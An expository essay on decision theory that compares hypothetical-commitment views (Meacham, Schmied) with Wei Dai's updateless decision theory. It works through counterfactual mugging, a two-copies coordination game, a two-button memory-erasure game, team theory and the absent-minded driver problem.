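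In one of these cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. She gets ½ unit of utility from the first piece, ¼ from the second, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop.

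Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that nothing is wrong with the theory, and that Eve is in a situation where agents who can't bind themselves are exploited. Meacham rejected this defense. He proposed instead that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act, given their initial beliefs, whether or not they ever had the chance. Schmied sums this up as "do as you would have bound yourself to do" and considers it the nearest academic relative of the theories from LessWrong.

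Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, its utilities and the acts open to it. Binding oneself then means having, for each comprehensive strategy, an extra act that leads directly to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced.

He distinguishes this from binding as willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it out. Willpower wouldn't help Eve if she also obeyed standard decision theory at every step, because she could carry out only plans to do what the theory recommends anyway. The everyday examples that make commitment seem familiar are mostly examples of willpower. A hypothetical plan appeals to an option the agent never had, and someone has to explain why it should matter to what the agent does now.

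Eve's problem does favour plans over Nesov's view in one respect. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so for every strategy that keeps her in Eden there is a slightly better one. No strategy is best, so her preference doesn't single one out. The guarantee of a best strategy was for finitely many observations and actions, but Eve faces infinitely many offers. If she makes a plan, she can just settle on a hundred pieces.

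Schmied argues that a missing option should matter because the agent can still make one very general commitment. This "great commitment" is a decision to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. According to Schmied, an agent that makes it behaves like one that follows functional decision theory, a later theory in the same family as timeless and updateless decision theory. He describes the underlying consideration as something like cooperating with one's past self. This consideration doesn't settle how to work out the consequences of a commitment, which he regards as the separate dispute between causal and evidential theorists.

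He also calls the great commitment tautologically good, but this seems to me true only of part of it. A causal agent has good reason to commit itself with regard to predictions that others will make later, but not predictions they have already made, since it can't affect those. Yudkowsky's causal AI, which rewrote itself at 7 a.m., committed itself only with regard to predictions made after that time. Schmied replies that this gap doesn't matter for human beings, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough. That may well be true of people's actual circumstances, but thought experiments such as Newcomb's problem can stipulate otherwise.

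In other situations, acting on a commitment one never made is plainly a mistake. In a game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who could visibly choose first would drive straight on, and the other would swerve. Gibbard (1992) points out in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* that if both drivers act as though they had chosen first, they crash. He and McClennen agreed that this way of reasoning is defective.

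Gibbard traces the mistake to confusing two kinds of conditional. Suppose he is good at sums and has won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only by marking the correct total on a test. He can truthfully say that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But he would be foolish to mark $130 for that reason, because marking it wouldn't make the total $130. Causal decision theorists see paying Omega the same way. If the agent is going to pay, then Omega has predicted it, but paying doesn't cause the prediction. A defender of UDT replies that Omega's prediction, unlike the sum, does depend on what the agent's algorithm returns. Asking what one would have committed to can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on which side one's earlier self would have taken.

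### The creator's lookup table

Dai ran into this problem in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He had imagined two people who each design an AI for a series of tests. The last test is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the AIs, neither of which can see the other's code. He thought the designers would want their AIs to defect, and would add an exception to the AIs' decision theory if it recommended cooperating. Dai disliked exceptions, so he looked for a rule that would never need one.

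Dai's rule is that the AI should do what its creator would want. When the AI receives an input, it supposes that its creator had enough time and computing power to fill in a lookup table with the best output for every input the AI might encounter. It then returns the entry for that input. Dai named this "exceptionless" decision theory, and another commenter suggested "pass the buck" decision theory. The plan is hypothetical because nobody writes the table, and its supposed author is the creator rather than the AI that follows it.

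At first Dai thought this solved counterfactual mugging, because a table in which the AI pays maximizes the creator's expected utility at the time of coding. Then a commenter asked about a game that Omega had started before the creator began to code. The creator doesn't know about the game, but the AI does, and it also knows that the coin has landed heads, the side on which Omega asks for $100.

Dai saw no difficulty yet. The creator would think it very unlikely that such a game was under way, but would give heads and tails equal chances if it was. The commenter then supposed that the creator is a causal decision theorist, and that Omega had already made its prediction. Let g be the creator's probability that there is a game, and k its probability that Omega has predicted payment. Compared with an AI that never meets Omega, the two possible entries are worth:

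Pay: g × [½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 × k]

Refuse: g × [½ × 0 + ½ × 10,000 × k]

The causal creator uses the same k in both lines because the entry it chooses now can't change the prediction. Refusing is therefore better by 50 × g dollars, whatever k is. An evidential creator treats the entry as evidence about the prediction. If Omega predicts perfectly, k is 1 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", so paying is better by 4,950 × g dollars. The small chance that the game exists multiplies both lines equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dai agreed that an AI with a causal creator would refuse in this case.

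| What determines the response to heads | Omega predicts after coding | Omega predicts before coding |
|---|---|---|
| Table of a causal creator | Pay | Refuse |
| Table of an evidential creator who doesn't know how the coin landed | Pay | Pay |
| Nesov's optimum, with equal weight on heads and tails | Pay | Pay |

The two definitions therefore imply different behaviour. On Nesov's definition, it doesn't matter whether Omega or the creator acted first. With the lookup table, two AIs that have the same money at stake and give the same weights to heads and tails can act differently because of how their creators reasoned and when those creators started work.

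Nesov's optimum includes paying because his definition lets the prediction vary with the strategy. Equal weights alone aren't enough, since someone who gives equal weight to heads and tails but holds the prediction fixed will also prefer refusing, by $50. A creator who reasoned as Nesov does would fill in the same table. Dai similarly conjectured that an exceptionless AI whose creator used timeless decision theory would be equivalent to an AI that used timeless decision theory itself. With a creator who used causal decision theory, he expected the AI to be reflectively consistent and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but to defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

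The hypothetical plan matches Nesov's optimum in every case only if the planner has the right preference, has not updated on anything relevant, and recognizes the same logical dependences. Specifying such a planner requires specifying everything that Nesov's definition uses, so it is hard to see what the planner contributes.

If the planner is a real individual, we have to choose which one. The same commenter wondered whether an AI whose creator was also a machine should use the beliefs of its creator's creator. An AI also continually produces its own later states, so its past selves are creators too, and its decisions shouldn't depend on which of them we call the creator. The commenter couldn't turn this intuition into a claim we could prove or refute.

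Someone else objected that a human creator runs on a brain and doesn't follow a decision theory, and Yudkowsky thought the words "would want" hid all the complexity. Dai answered that the AI should start from the creator's prior and memories at the time of coding and find the table that is best according to the creator's decision theory. For human creators, he suggested approximating the person with a selection of decision theories, priors and utility functions. He said he was exploring the idea and did not claim that it was good AI design.

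One could try to avoid the problem by planning earlier. A reader of Schmied's essay proposed imagining a commitment made at any time before one learned that one would face the problem. This works for an evidential planner, which the reader had in mind, but not for a causal one. When Omega's game began before the coding, the creator knew nothing of it, and a causal creator would still have chosen refusal.

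Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. A causal agent that can bind itself from the first moment of its life still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Even an evidential agent takes both boxes if its initial beliefs already include what is in them. Meacham doesn't count this against evidential theory, because the agent never expects taking one box to make it rich. But it shows that a hypothetical plan depends on which beliefs count as the agent's initial ones, and there is no earlier self to correct them.

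### What a commitment explains

Even where a hypothetical plan and Nesov's optimum agree, the reasons for paying differ. A plan explains why it would have been good to be committed, but it is less clear that this makes it rational to pay once the coin has landed heads. A reader of Schmied's essay compared this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, in which following the best rule sometimes requires an act that isn't itself the best. On that reading, the best decision procedure sometimes recommends irrational acts. Schmied answered that proponents of UDT make the stranger claim that the apparently irrational act is the correct one. He agrees with them, and offers commitment mainly as a way for people who disagree to accept the same behaviour.

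Dai opposed the compromise in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Schmied had written that his theory is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Dai didn't want to concede this until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, in which one should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that decision theorists already separate the choice between causal and evidential reasoning from the choice between updating and not updating, so saying that rationality has two sides wouldn't be a big step.

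I think Dai is right that something is missing here. If paying is irrational and nothing physically forces the agent to pay, it needs a reason to keep the commitment. Schmied defends the plan view by citing loyalty to one's past self, but a person who doesn't value such loyalty has no reason to pay. Nesov's reason is that the agent, by its own preference, still ranks the paying strategy first. This doesn't require loyalty, but it does require the agent to still care about the tails world after seeing heads.

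### Situations the planner never considered

A stored plan gives no guidance in a situation that its maker never thought of. Hypothetical plans are meant to fill this gap, and formally they do, because Dai's table has an entry for every input and Meacham's comprehensive strategy has an act for every decision problem. But if the creator gave no probability at all to meeting Omega, then g is zero and both possible entries are equally good, so nothing determines which one belongs in the table.

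There may be no single plan that the creator would have chosen if it had thought of Omega. Its choice would have depended on the probabilities it gave to Omega and to beings like No-mega that reward refusal. The creator never formed these probabilities, and there may be several reasonable ways to assign them.

Nesov's view has a related gap. His optimum covers only the worlds that the agent's preference covers, and an agent whose preference gives no weight to worlds containing Omega is indifferent between paying and refusing. The difference is that an agent can have a preference about a world it has never thought of. Dai's original post suggested an agent that has preferences over all mathematical structures by default, since nobody can rule out that all of them exist. Such an agent would have a preference about every situation that can be described mathematically. Dai noted that the agent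 would need a general method for handling logical uncertainty to act on these preferences, and that its designer would need a way to translate vague human preferences into exact ones about mathematical objects.

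## Dai's two procedures: choosing one response or a whole strategy

A ranking of strategies determines which is best, but the agent still needs a procedure for acting on it. Dai proposed two. In UDT 1.0, from 2009, the agent looks for the best response to the observation it has made. In UDT 1.1, from February 2010, it looks for the best complete strategy and then performs that strategy's response to the observation. Dai assumed the two would lead to the same behaviour until he found a counterexample.

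### Choosing one response

In UDT 1.0, the agent receives an input X, which records its memories and current perceptions. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how the world programs would run if its algorithm returned Y on X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, with S for the agent's decision algorithm, the output is

Y* = argmax_Y E[U | S(X) = Y]

Here "argmax" picks the Y that maximizes the expression, and the expectation uses the prior. The condition S(X) = Y means that the algorithm outputs Y when given input X. It doesn't mean that the agent has received X.

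McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a formal write-up from 2011, spelled out the expectation as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability that Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine assigns to a list E of execution histories if the algorithm returns Y on input X. Every list includes the worlds where the agent never receives X, so the algorithm uses X to choose a response but not to remove anything from the sum.

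Suppose the agent in the umbrella example sees clouds. The cloudy worlds contribute 3.5 to expected utility if it takes the umbrella and 2 if it leaves it. The clear-sky worlds' contribution depends on what the agent would do under a clear sky. UDT 1.0 isn't choosing that response now, so it has to estimate it. If the agent expects that it would leave the umbrella under a clear sky, the totals are 8.0 for taking it under clouds and 6.5 for leaving it. If it expects that it would take it, they are 7.0 and 5.5. Taking the umbrella under clouds is better by 1.5 either way, so a wrong estimate of the clear-sky response doesn't change the agent's choice.

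Yudkowsky preferred this procedure to Nesov's version because each instance decides locally and needs no special vantage point. But that is an advantage only if the separate choices together form the most preferred strategy. Dai had often described UDT 1.0 as finding the best function S* and returning S*(X), but *Towards a New Decision Theory* didn't specify that the agent should optimize the function as a whole. He had relied on the logical dependence between instances to achieve this.

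### Two copies that must differ

In Dai's counterexample, Omega tells the agent that Omega has just copied it and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. The agent's number is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise. The copies have the same code and preferences and differ only in their inputs.

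On input 1, UDT 1.0 has to compare S(1) = A with S(1) = B. Neither choice has a definite value until the agent has some belief about what that choice implies for S(2).

Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. The options play identical roles in the game, so by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Copy 1 then expects $0 whichever option it chooses. Both copies choose the same option and get $0.

Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By the same symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Copy 1 expects $10 from either option, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. Both get $0, and their belief that they would choose differently was false.

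Less certain beliefs don't help if they are symmetric in this way. Let p be the probability that the other copy chooses differently, whichever option this copy takes. Then A and B are each worth $10 × p, so they tie for every value of p. Two copies that break the tie in the same way will choose the same option. If each could toss its own coin, they would get $5 on average, half of the $10 available.

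The game is easy for a person, and some of Dai's readers explained how they would play it. He replied that they had missed the point, because he wanted to know whether an algorithm could reach the right answer by considering logical dependence alone. A designer needs one procedure for this and every other problem the agent might face. One reader asked why anyone should want that if the aim is just to make the right decisions. It mattered because UDT 1.0 had no other way to coordinate its instances. Dai suspected that timeless decision theory had the same fault, but said he didn't understand it well enough to be sure.

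### Choosing the whole strategy

Under UDT 1.1, an agent that receives X first puts X aside. It goes through every function f from inputs to outputs that it could implement, and estimates how the world programs would run under each. Once it has found the best function, f*, it looks up its response to X:

f* = argmax_f Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

output = f*(X)

M now gives the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements f. In the two-copies problem there are four functions to consider.

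| Strategy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |

AB and BA are equally good, and the procedure chooses whichever comes first in its list, which here is AB. Copy 1 therefore returns A. Copy 2 uses the same list, so it also chooses AB and returns B.

UDT 1.0 fails here because it has to infer one copy's response from the other's. UDT 1.1 avoids this inference by choosing a whole strategy, which specifies both responses. It still needs M for anything else that depends on its algorithm, such as Omega's prediction in counterfactual mugging or the move of an opponent with different code, so the wider problem of logical dependence remains.

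UDT 1.1 also can't do worse than UDT 1.0, as judged by the prior, provided its estimates are accurate. A UDT 1.0 agent's responses to its inputs form a function from inputs to outputs, and that function is among UDT 1.1's candidates. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar argument to show that choosing a strategy, which they call policy selection, is at least as good as conditioning on what one has observed, because an agent that selects strategies can always select the one that imitates conditioning. They add that an agent that conditions can't always imitate the best strategy. They assume that the possible observations and actions are given, and leave open how an agent would identify them.

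The change also made Dai's procedure fit the way Nesov used the name in 2009, which was for choosing a whole strategy. UDT 1.0 doesn't fit that usage, even though it judges each action by the prior.

### What breaks the tie

The two-copies problem also complicates the claim that preference determines the strategy. The agent ranks AB and BA equally, above the other two strategies, but the copies need to follow the same one. If copy 1 follows AB and copy 2 follows BA, both return A and they get nothing, even though each has correctly identified a best strategy.

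UDT 1.1 avoids this because both copies break ties by the same rule, which can be as arbitrary as alphabetical order. Soares and Fallenstein's version of UDT, which searches for proofs, implicitly contains such a rule. Their algorithm takes the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the strategies in a fixed order. It returns the first strategy that it can prove leads to that outcome if chosen. If it finds no such proof, it returns the first strategy in the order. In Dai's game, two copies of this algorithm would find a proof for the same winning strategy first, because they search in the same order.

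Changing the preference to remove the tie makes UDT 1.0 succeed under only one of Dai's two suppositions. Suppose Omega adds a cent to each copy's payment if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so that AB is the only best strategy. If each copy believes that the other will do the opposite of what it does, UDT 1.0 succeeds, because copy 1 gets more by returning A and copy 2 gets more by returning B. If each copy believes that the other will do the same as it does, both still expect nothing from either option, so the extra cent makes no difference. UDT 1.1 compares whole strategies, so it finds AB directly.

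Nesov had said that an agent's instances coordinate through their common algorithm. A shared tie-breaking rule is part of that algorithm, so his view can accommodate the rule, and the instances don't have to meet to agree on it. But the rule isn't part of their preference. When several strategies tie for best, preference rules out the others, and something else has to determine which of the tied strategies the instances follow.

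Dai described his fix as straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. He later posed a harder game for two agents that are identical except for their preferences. Each chooses C or D. If they choose the same option, both get 0. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4. Both want their choices to differ, but each would rather be the one that chooses D, so they have no shared ranking of outcomes to choose by. Dai could see no principled way for them to decide between the two good outcomes.

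The simpler game made Dai pessimistic about a hope he had shared with others, that agents pursuing their own preferences while taking logical dependence into account would reach an outcome that was good and fair to all of them. If dependence isn't always enough to produce such an outcome among copies of a single agent, it is unlikely to be enough among strangers. He suggested working from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge preferences and then finding a way to get agents to join.

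### Whether the strategy has to come first

In Dai's description, UDT 1.1 computes a complete strategy after the input arrives. Each copy already has its number when it works by itself through the four strategies. The procedure therefore differs from the advance planning that Yudkowsky had objected to, although it sounds similar.

McAllister reverses the order of the steps. In his version, the algorithm first finds f* by a calculation that doesn't depend on any input. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). If it stores f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

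An ideal agent responds the same way whether it calculates f* before its input arrives, after it arrives, or again at every input, because X doesn't appear in the formula for f*. This requires M, the utility function, the list of strategies and the tie-breaking rule to stay the same throughout. An agent that meets this condition can store its strategy or recalculate it each time, and nobody who observed only its responses could tell which. Any instance can therefore take up the vantage point in UDT 1.1, which is not a time or a place, by leaving its own input out of the calculation.

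The creator's lookup table was different because its contents could depend on when it was coded. In UDT 1.1, M estimates what would follow if the algorithm implemented f, including what this would imply about predictions Omega made long ago.

The order can matter when the agent's mathematical beliefs are still changing. If copy 2 has an hour to think and copy 1 has a minute, they may estimate the consequences of the four strategies slightly differently, and one may settle on AB and the other on BA. Storing a strategy before the copying would prevent this mismatch, but it would also commit both copies to a strategy based on what the agent believed at that time.

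McAllister noticed another difficulty: an agent that can't limit its future memory can't limit the length of its inputs, so it has infinitely many functions to compare, and there may be no best one. Nesov replied that the algorithm defines what makes a decision optimal but doesn't specify how to compute it. An agent with limited resources would look for a finite approximation that improves as it gets more computing power and ingenuity. Nesov had drawn the same distinction in his answer to Yudkowsky. It doesn't supply an optimum where none exists, but it still allows an agent to do better or worse.

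Nesov also questioned whether an input-output function could represent a strategy. An agent and its environment respond to each other repeatedly, which seems more like a conversation than a single lookup. Dai answered that the input includes the agent's entire memory, so each stage of the exchange is a different input with its own output. Nesov accepted that this works.

### Whether the right beliefs would be enough

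Despite Dai's counterexample, Nesov kept looking for a solution in which each copy decides only its own action. In the discussion that accompanied McAllister's write-up, Nesov proposed that each copy treat the other as part of its environment and estimate what the other will do. A copy with two options would then consider only two statements about itself, one for each option, and would not have to represent a whole strategy. The strategy would exist mostly "in the environment". Dai replied that this had been his approach in UDT 1.0 and asked how it avoided the problem.

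Nesov thought that Dai's mistake was to assume symmetry. Only one of S(1) = A and S(1) = B is true, and the false one implies anything, so a proof about one option needn't have a counterpart for the other. The agent works with probabilities for such implications, which depend on what it can prove with its resources. The inputs 1 and 2 are different objects, and a search for proofs might treat them differently. Even a slight difference could be enough, since copy 1 returns A if it thinks that, whatever it does, copy 2 is slightly more likely than not to return B.

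But the tilts also have to be compatible. If each copy leans towards thinking that the other returns B, both return A and get nothing. Dai could see nothing in UDT 1.0 that would break the symmetry. Nesov's answer relies on the mathematical intuition to break it, but neither of them had specified how that intuition works.

In McAllister's example, the game is one world program that runs the algorithm twice, and utility is the total paid to both copies. Each copy has definite beliefs about how the program will run.

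| Copy | Expects if it returns A | Expects if it returns B | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, worth $20 | BB, worth $0 | A |
| 2 | AA, worth $0 | AB, worth $20 | B |

With these beliefs, UDT 1.0 wins the full $20. The beliefs are also sensible here, because if somebody forced copy 1 to return B, copy 2 would still return B, just as copy 1 expects. McAllister concluded that some UDT 1.0 agents solve Dai's problem, and that the problem alone therefore doesn't require a new procedure.

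Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then given them beliefs that made them do it. In the same way, one could construct an agent that makes the best or worst choice in any given situation. A designer chooses a mathematical intuition, which is a general method of estimating mathematical facts, but can't choose which beliefs it produces for a particular game.

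McAllister tried to meet the charge with conditions that don't mention which beliefs win:

- The agent is certain which history would follow from each output.
- It gets the utility it expects from the output it actually returns.
- If somebody forced one copy to return a different output and left the other alone, the history would be the one the agent had predicted for that output.

Sixteen ways of filling in the beliefs with certainties are consistent with the copy's own output. Only two of them satisfy the other conditions, and they lead to AB and BA. This improves on the bare example because the winning beliefs now follow from general requirements.

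However, it doesn't replace UDT 1.1, because two sets of beliefs remain and a designer still needs an arbitrary rule to choose between them. McAllister suggested alphabetical order, the same kind of rule UDT 1.1 uses to choose between strategies. Nesov also objected to the first condition, since nothing in the game's description would let an agent be certain what the other copy will choose.

A drawback of the third condition is that each copy holds the other's response fixed while it considers changing its own, so the conditions guarantee only that neither copy could gain by changing alone. That is enough to ensure a win in Dai's game, but in other games a strategy can meet that standard without being the best one. McAllister wasn't optimistic that his conditions would work in general, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the third excluded every winning UDT 1.0 agent in some other game.

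Nesov's objection seems right. An existence proof shows that UDT 1.0 is compatible with the correct choice, but Dai had asked for a procedure that finds it. Nesov hadn't produced such a procedure either. He admitted that the game is simple for the agent before it receives its number, because that agent controls both copies, and that it was far from clear how one copy could control the other afterwards. He still expected a local solution to exist, because one can pose the same game for two agents with nothing in common and no shared past. He thought the key might be that the two agents are equivalent if one ignores their observations, but he had only a sketch.

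### The number of strategies

UDT 1.1 pays for its reliability with a much larger search. If A is the set of possible actions and O the set of possible observations, there are |A| choices for each of |O| entries, which makes

|A|^|O|

strategies. With 300 possible observations and a yes-or-no response to each, that is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. An agent that could evaluate a billion strategies a second would need about 6 × 10^73 years to get through them. UDT 1.0 evaluates two outputs when an input arrives, and 600 if it eventually faces all 300 inputs.

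Almost all the work is in finding the table, since storing 300 yes-or-no answers takes only 300 bits. That work also grows very quickly with what the agent can remember, because every possible state of memory counts as a separate input, as in the earlier example of ten successive observations.

To keep things simple, Dai presented UDT 1.0 as a brute-force search, but expected a real agent to do something cleverer. We can reasonably read UDT 1.1 the same way. An agent can safely choose its responses one at a time in the umbrella example, but not in the two-copies problem. Before choosing them separately, it has to know which of its responses affect one another.

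## How individually best choices can miss the best strategy

An agent that chooses its responses one at a time can check every one of them, find nothing to improve, and still be following a poor strategy. To state this exactly, write s[o → a] for the strategy that responds to observation o with action a and otherwise agrees with s. A strategy s is locally optimal if

EU(s) ≥ EU(s[o → a]) for every observation o and every action a

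and globally optimal if

EU(s) ≥ EU(s′) for every strategy s′

Global optimality implies local optimality, because each s[o → a] is one of the strategies s′. The reverse holds in the umbrella example, where expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each response, but it can fail when responses interact.

Local optimality takes much less computation to check. For the agent with 300 yes-or-no responses, it means testing 300 single changes instead of comparing 2^300 strategies.

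### Two buttons

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a simple case of failure. An agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and offers the same choice again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

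| First press | Second press | Payment | Best single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 | None helps |
| Green | Red | $0 | Second press to green, for $10 |
| Red | Green | $0 | First press to green, for $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 | None helps |

Pressing red twice is locally optimal because changing either press alone reduces the payment from $5 to nothing. Getting the $10 requires changing both presses.

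Whether an agent using UDT 1.0 ends up there depends on what it expects of its other instance. Suppose it treats the two presses as independent and gives probability q to the other press being red. Pressing red is then worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better when

5q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q > 2/3

An instance with no idea what the other will do has q = 1/2 and presses green. It needs to be fairly pessimistic to press red. The threshold depends on the payments, however. Suppose that pressing green first and red second cost the agent $20, while red first and green second still paid nothing. Green would then be worth 10 − 30q to the first instance, which should press red if q exceeded 2/7. The best strategy would be the same, but the first instance would abandon it on a much weaker suspicion that the second will press red.

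The presses may not be independent, because the same algorithm makes both. Let a be the probability that the other press is red if this one is red, and b the probability that the other is red if this one is green. Pressing red is then worth 5a and pressing green 10(1 − b), so red is better only when a + 2b > 2. An instance that is certain the presses will match has a = 1 and b = 0, so it presses green. Even when a = 1, red is better only if b > 1/2, meaning that the other press would probably be red even if this one were green. Logical dependence between the presses can therefore keep UDT 1.0 out of the trap, but only if the agent's mathematical intuition recognizes it.

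In Dai's game, where two copies must choose different options, every locally optimal strategy is also globally optimal, because a copy can always turn a losing strategy into a winning one by changing its own choice. That game is difficult because its best strategies are tied. The button game has a single best strategy, so a tie-breaking rule would not help. UDT 1.1 solves both games.

As Demski and colleagues point out, the trap also depends on the agent knowing which press it is making. If the two occasions looked identical, the agent would have only one observation and one response to choose. UDT 1.0 would compare $10 for green with $5 for red and press green.

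### Making up for a mistake

The same payments illustrate Nesov's remark that one instance's error can put the best strategy out of reach. If the first instance presses red by mistake, the agent can get at most $5, and only if the second instance also presses red. If the second instance instead follows the best strategy and presses green, the agent gets nothing. Nesov thought it could be very important for the other instances to predict such a mistake, or at least notice it, and look for the best remaining result.

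The second instance can notice the mistake only if it has some record of the first press. Suppose a screen shows it the colour. A strategy now has three entries: the first press, the response to seeing green and the response to seeing red. The agent should press green first, and green again after seeing green. If it is certain to press green first, the entry for seeing red makes no difference to its expected utility. But if there is a 1% chance that its hand slips on the first press, responding to red with red brings the expected payment to $9.95, while responding with green leaves it at $9.90. So an agent whose prior assigns some probability to its own errors has a reason to choose a strategy that responds to red with red.

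Without a screen, the second instance can only predict the first press, and its prediction can lead both instances to the worse outcome. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to the first press being red. Pressing red then has an expected value of $3.50 and pressing green $3, so it presses red. If the first instance foresees this, its best response is also red, even though it would otherwise have pressed green. They get $5, and the second instance's prediction turns out to be right. Repeating the experiment wouldn't correct its belief, because the first press would be red every time.

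It is hard to say which instance made the mistake here, because each chose correctly given the other's choice. In Nesov's loop, each instance makes the best decision given the others' decisions, and both green-green and red-red satisfy that condition. The shared preference ranks green-green higher, but mutual adjustment alone doesn't lead the instances there. Nesov's account needs something more to select the right solution, such as a comparison of whole strategies, or initial beliefs that happen to be on the right side of the threshold.

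### When changing one response is enough

Economists had studied this gap long before UDT. Team theory deals with people who share one aim but act on different information. Roy Radner, who published the standard result in 1962, called a team's strategy person-by-person optimal when no member can improve the expected outcome by changing only their own decision rule. If we treat each of an agent's observations as a separate team member, person-by-person optimality is the same as local optimality.

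Radner showed that person-by-person optimality guarantees the best result for the team when the payoff is a concave, differentiable function of everyone's actions and a technical condition holds. Concave means the payoff of a mixture of two joint actions, such as the point halfway between them, is at least the corresponding average of their payoffs. Differentiable means the payoff has no kinks.

At a person-by-person optimum, a small change by any one member has no positive first-order effect on the payoff. If the payoff function has no kinks, the first-order effect of several small changes together is the sum of their separate effects, so it isn't positive either. If the function is also concave, it never rises above its tangent at that point, so larger joint changes can't help.

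For example, suppose two instances that can't communicate each produce some quantity towards a total of 10. Their shared utility is

−(10 − x − y)² − x² − y²

which penalizes the shortfall and each one's effort. Whatever y is, the best x is (10 − y)/2, and the same holds the other way round. If the first instance expects the second to produce nothing, it should produce 5. The best reply to 5 is 2.5, the best reply to 2.5 is 3.75, and continuing in this way brings both to 3⅓, which is the joint optimum. A mistaken expectation at the start does no lasting harm, because further reasoning corrects it.

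The payoff in the button game isn't concave, even if the instances can press at random, which makes their choices continuous. If each press is red with probability ½, the expected payment is $3.75, below the $7.50 halfway between the payments for two green and two red presses. Concavity also isn't enough without the other condition. Suppose one instance makes left shoes, the other makes right shoes, and only complete pairs count. The payoff is then concave but has a kink wherever the numbers of left and right shoes are equal. If neither instance is making any shoes, neither can increase the payoff by changing only its own output.

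Radner's conditions suit problems in which actions are quantities and losses from error increase smoothly. They are a poor fit for the cases that motivated UDT, in which an agent either pays or refuses and a predictor reacts to that choice.

### The absent-minded driver

In the button game, the agent forgets what it did but still knows which press it is making. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who doesn't even know which junction he has reached. His highway has two junctions. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

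The driver has only one observation, so his whole strategy is a single response. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best strategy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected value of 4/3. If randomized responses count as outputs, UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 have the same options here and give the same answer.

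The dispute is about how the driver should reason once he reaches a junction. Suppose he has planned to continue every time, the better of his two plans that use no randomness. At a junction he thinks it equally likely that he is at the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from continuing. As Piccione and Rubinstein observed, he wants to abandon his plan although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. But if his plan is now to leave, he would have left at the first junction, so he must still be there and should continue, as he originally planned.

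Giving him the best random plan doesn't remove the puzzle. With p = 2/3 he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two trips out of three. First junctions therefore make up 3/5 of all the junctions he comes to. Suppose he keeps this 3/5 fixed and picks a new probability q of continuing, to use now and at any later junction:

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q)

This is greatest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. But the improvement is illusory, because a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of only 1 and reaches the second junction less often than the calculation assumes.

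Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agreed that the driver's considerations differ between planning and acting, but denied that there is a paradox. On their account, the driver at a junction controls only what he does there and takes what he does at the other junction as given. If he is at the first junction, continuing takes him to the second, where his plan is worth 2. If he is already at the second, continuing is worth 1.

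Continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

He has no reason to depart from the plan. For any plan p, the advantage of continuing over leaving on this one occasion is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of the planning formula, so the advantage is zero at the same p that maximizes the formula.

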